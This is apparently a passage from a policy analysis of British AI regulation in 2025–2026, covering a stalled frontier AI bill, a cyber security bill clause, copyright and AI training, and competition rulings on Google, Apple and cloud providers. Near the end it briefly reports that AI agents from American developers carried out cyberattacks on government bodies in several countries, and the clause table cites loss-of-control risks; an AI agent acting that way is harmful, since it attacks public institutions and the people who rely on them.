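Britain had no frontier AI law, so one cannot have caused the 7%. Data protection, online safety rules or ordinary business decisions might have. The difference between Britain and the EU, which has the AI Act and stricter rules on digital markets, is four releases in every hundred. Even if Britain copied all the EU's rules and developers reacted in the same way, most new models would still arrive on time. But the percentages do not measure how long the delays lasted or how important the models were, and one long delay to a very capable model could matter more than several short delays.

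Narayan said that two trial programmes had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of government code, across 18 departments. Losing access to the newest models would make that work harder.

#### Is it a frontier AI law by another route?

The clause would do some of what Labour promised in 2024, though for a different set of companies and at a different time.

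| | Frontier AI bill, as first planned | Cyber bill clause |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Developers of the most powerful models | Potentially any AI developer on which an essential service depends |
| Main risks | Dangerous capabilities in general | Cyberattacks and loss of control that threaten essential services |
| Testing | Developers would give AISI their largest models | On Smith's reading, the government could test systems or make developers test them |
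| Timing | Before release | Probably once an essential service uses the model or plans to |
| Progress by early December 2026 | Not introduced | In a bill that had not yet become law; further rules to follow |

The clause might not cover a powerful new model until someone built it into an essential service, even though it could cover a small, ordinary model used by a power station. But hospitals, banks and energy companies all use the leading models, so ministers could probably apply the clause to most American frontier developers.

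The clause could become part of a frontier AI law, but it would not establish routine pre-release testing unless ministers wrote demanding rules under it and then used them. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said in December that a legal duty to test would be counterproductive. The clause can be reconciled with his position, because the government could hold the power to order a test in reserve without requiring one for every new model. A developer might still wonder why ministers wanted the power if they thought using it was unwise.

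### Copyright and AI training

In December 2024 Starmer's government proposed, as its preferred option, an "opt-out" system that would let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners objected. Authors, musicians and newspapers said they would have to police thousands of companies to protect work they already owned. More than 1,000 musicians released a nearly silent album in protest.

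American developers also disliked the proposal, but because they found it too restrictive. OpenAI wanted a broad exception with no opt-out, so that it could train in Britain without first checking who had objected. Google wanted more freedom to train than the government was offering.

The creative industries prevailed, at least for a time. In the online responses to the government's consultation, 88% wanted AI companies to obtain a licence in every case and only 3% supported the opt-out. People with a strong interest in copyright were more likely to respond, so these percentages reflect who had organised rather than public opinion. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

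OpenAI paused Stargate UK the following month, and news reports named copyright as one of its concerns. Ministers did not respond by granting the copyright exception the company wanted. Breese reported that at Labour's autumn conference, Narayan was still exaggerating how strictly existing law limited the training of frontier models in Britain.

This is probably the best evidence against a general fear of losing investment. Developers wanted a particular change to the law, and one of them stopped a project that ministers had celebrated, but the law did not change. The creative industries were also important to the economy. The government estimated that they added more than £120 billion a year, about four times the £31 billion that technology companies had pledged over several years.

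But ministers left copyright law unchanged, as they did the law on frontier AI. That helped musicians and newspapers, because AI companies already needed permission to use their work. The same inaction helped frontier AI developers, who had no law to break. A cautious government could produce both results without favouring either side.

Developers also had less to lose than the public argument suggested. In November 2025 the High Court rejected most of Getty Images' case against Stability AI. It held that Stability's image generator was not an illegal copy of Getty's photographs, because the model did not store them. If higher courts agree, a company can train its model abroad and offer it in Britain without breaking that part of copyright law. American developers would then keep their British customers even if they could not train in Britain, which few had planned to do anyway.

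### Google, Apple and the cloud companies

Google pledged £5 billion to Britain on 16 September 2025. On 10 October, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to set special rules for a company with lasting power over a market. Google handled more than 90% of British searches. On 22 October, the CMA gave Apple and Google the same status for their mobile platforms, including their app stores. The CMA can fine either company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking any resulting rules.

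Both companies objected. Google said many of the measures under discussion would hold back innovation and growth in Britain and could slow product launches. Apple warned against copying EU rules, which it said harmed privacy and security.

In January 2026 the CMA proposed its first rules for Google's search business. One would let publishers keep their articles out of Google's AI summaries without disappearing from ordinary search results. Newspapers had complained that people who read the summaries had no reason to visit their websites. The CMA, a competition regulator, proposed this limit on Google's use of other people's work while ministers were still undecided about copyright.

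In February the CMA took a lighter approach to app stores, turning to commitments from Apple and Google to treat app developers more fairly instead of immediately imposing detailed requirements. Commitments are quicker to agree but usually harder to enforce.

The CMA took a similar approach to cloud computing, where Amazon and Microsoft are the largest suppliers. In July 2025 a CMA panel had recommended that the regulator consider strategic market status for both. In March 2026 the CMA relied instead on the two companies' offers to make switching cheaper and easier for customers, although it also announced an investigation into Microsoft's business software.

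Critics think ministers had pushed the CMA in this direction, although the regulator is independent and ministers could not order it to drop a case. In January 2025 the government removed its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, and temporarily replaced him with Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business. In May the government formally told the CMA to give more weight to growth and investment.

A general wish for investment explains the timing better than the Technology Prosperity Deal does, since the deal came later. The pressure did not stop the CMA from acting against Google and Apple within weeks of the deal, but it may have had more influence on the remedies. The CMA had to decide on strategic market status by a legal deadline, but it could then choose between strict rules and voluntary commitments. On app stores and cloud computing, it chose what the companies would have preferred.

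### Why frontier AI rules fared differently

| Rule | How visible was the harm? | Who in Britain wanted it? | Likely cost to the companies | Legal powers when the dispute began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online safety and chatbots | Very; victims could see the images | Victims, parents, children's charities | Moderate, with the risk of very large fines | Strong for X, incomplete for chatbots |
| Cyber bill clause | Growing in 2026 | Peers, security specialists | Unclear until ministers write the detailed rules | Existing cyber rules, but few powers over AI developers |
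| Copyright | Clear to creators, less so to others | A large and well-organised industry | Potentially high for training in Britain | Existing copyright law |
| Competition | Moderate; businesses noticed fees and lost traffic | Publishers, app developers, smaller rivals | Potentially high for Google and Apple | Strong, under a 2024 law |
| Frontier AI bill | Low until 2026 | MPs, researchers, campaigners | Low for the original bill, higher if a regulator could stop releases | Almost none |

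The likely cost to companies does not explain the pattern very well. Strategic market status can threaten the way Google and Apple make money. Copyright claims can also be expensive, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle an American lawsuit over pirated books. The original frontier AI bill would mostly have required companies to continue testing they had already agreed to. If investors resisted rules more when the direct cost was higher, that bill should have been one of the easier ones to pass.

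Direct cost may be the wrong measure, though, because frontier developers compete to release the best model. A regulator that could delay a release by two months might do them more damage than one that charged a fee. Developers would then have a reason to resist even a bill that was cheap to comply with, but there is little public evidence that they threatened to withdraw investment over it.

Existing legal powers explain more. Ofcom and the CMA could act against American companies under laws Parliament had passed before the deal. The measures planned for the frontier AI bill needed new legislation, either a separate Act or provisions in another one, and a minister could spend months getting it through Parliament.

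Ministers could have used another bill to require firms to submit models to AISI, as they used a crime bill for their powers over chatbots and a cyber security bill for their clause on AI incidents. Even a short duty might have been controversial in either bill, and might not have fitted its subject. But a lack of parliamentary time cannot fully explain why the government never tried to legislate for pre-release testing alone.

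The other difference is who would have been angry if ministers had done nothing. People harmed by Grok could show what had happened to them, and songwriters and newspaper editors had unions, trade associations and access to the press. The benefits of testing frontier models are spread across the whole population, and the press doesn't report accidents that testing prevented.

In a survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm. But few people were likely to vote against Starmer because he had not introduced a frontier AI bill.

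The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies usually get their way on subjects voters pay little attention to, and that politicians have more to gain from opposing companies when a subject becomes prominent. If he is right, weak public demand and strong business influence partly overlap as explanations. Developers would not need to resist frontier rules any harder than Google resisted the CMA, because they faced less pressure.

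Events in 2026 support this. Breese describes reports that AI agents made by American developers had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of acting irresponsibly. Ministers proposed the cyber bill clause as the danger became easier to see, even though Britain was still seeking American investment and trying to revive the technology deal.

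Ministers chose a rule about protecting power stations and hospitals over the general duty on developers that Labour had promised. Narayan, explaining to Parliament why AI required action, began with deepfake fraud and the nudification tools used to humiliate and blackmail people, then turned to autonomous agents. A minister can defend a rule against such fraud and abuse to voters and to Washington by pointing to the victims. Ministers cannot defend a law on pre-release testing that way until Britain has had a serious accident, so weak demand explains the missing law better than unusually strong resistance from investors. Fear of American developers or their government may still help explain why ministers chose a cyber security clause once demand grew.
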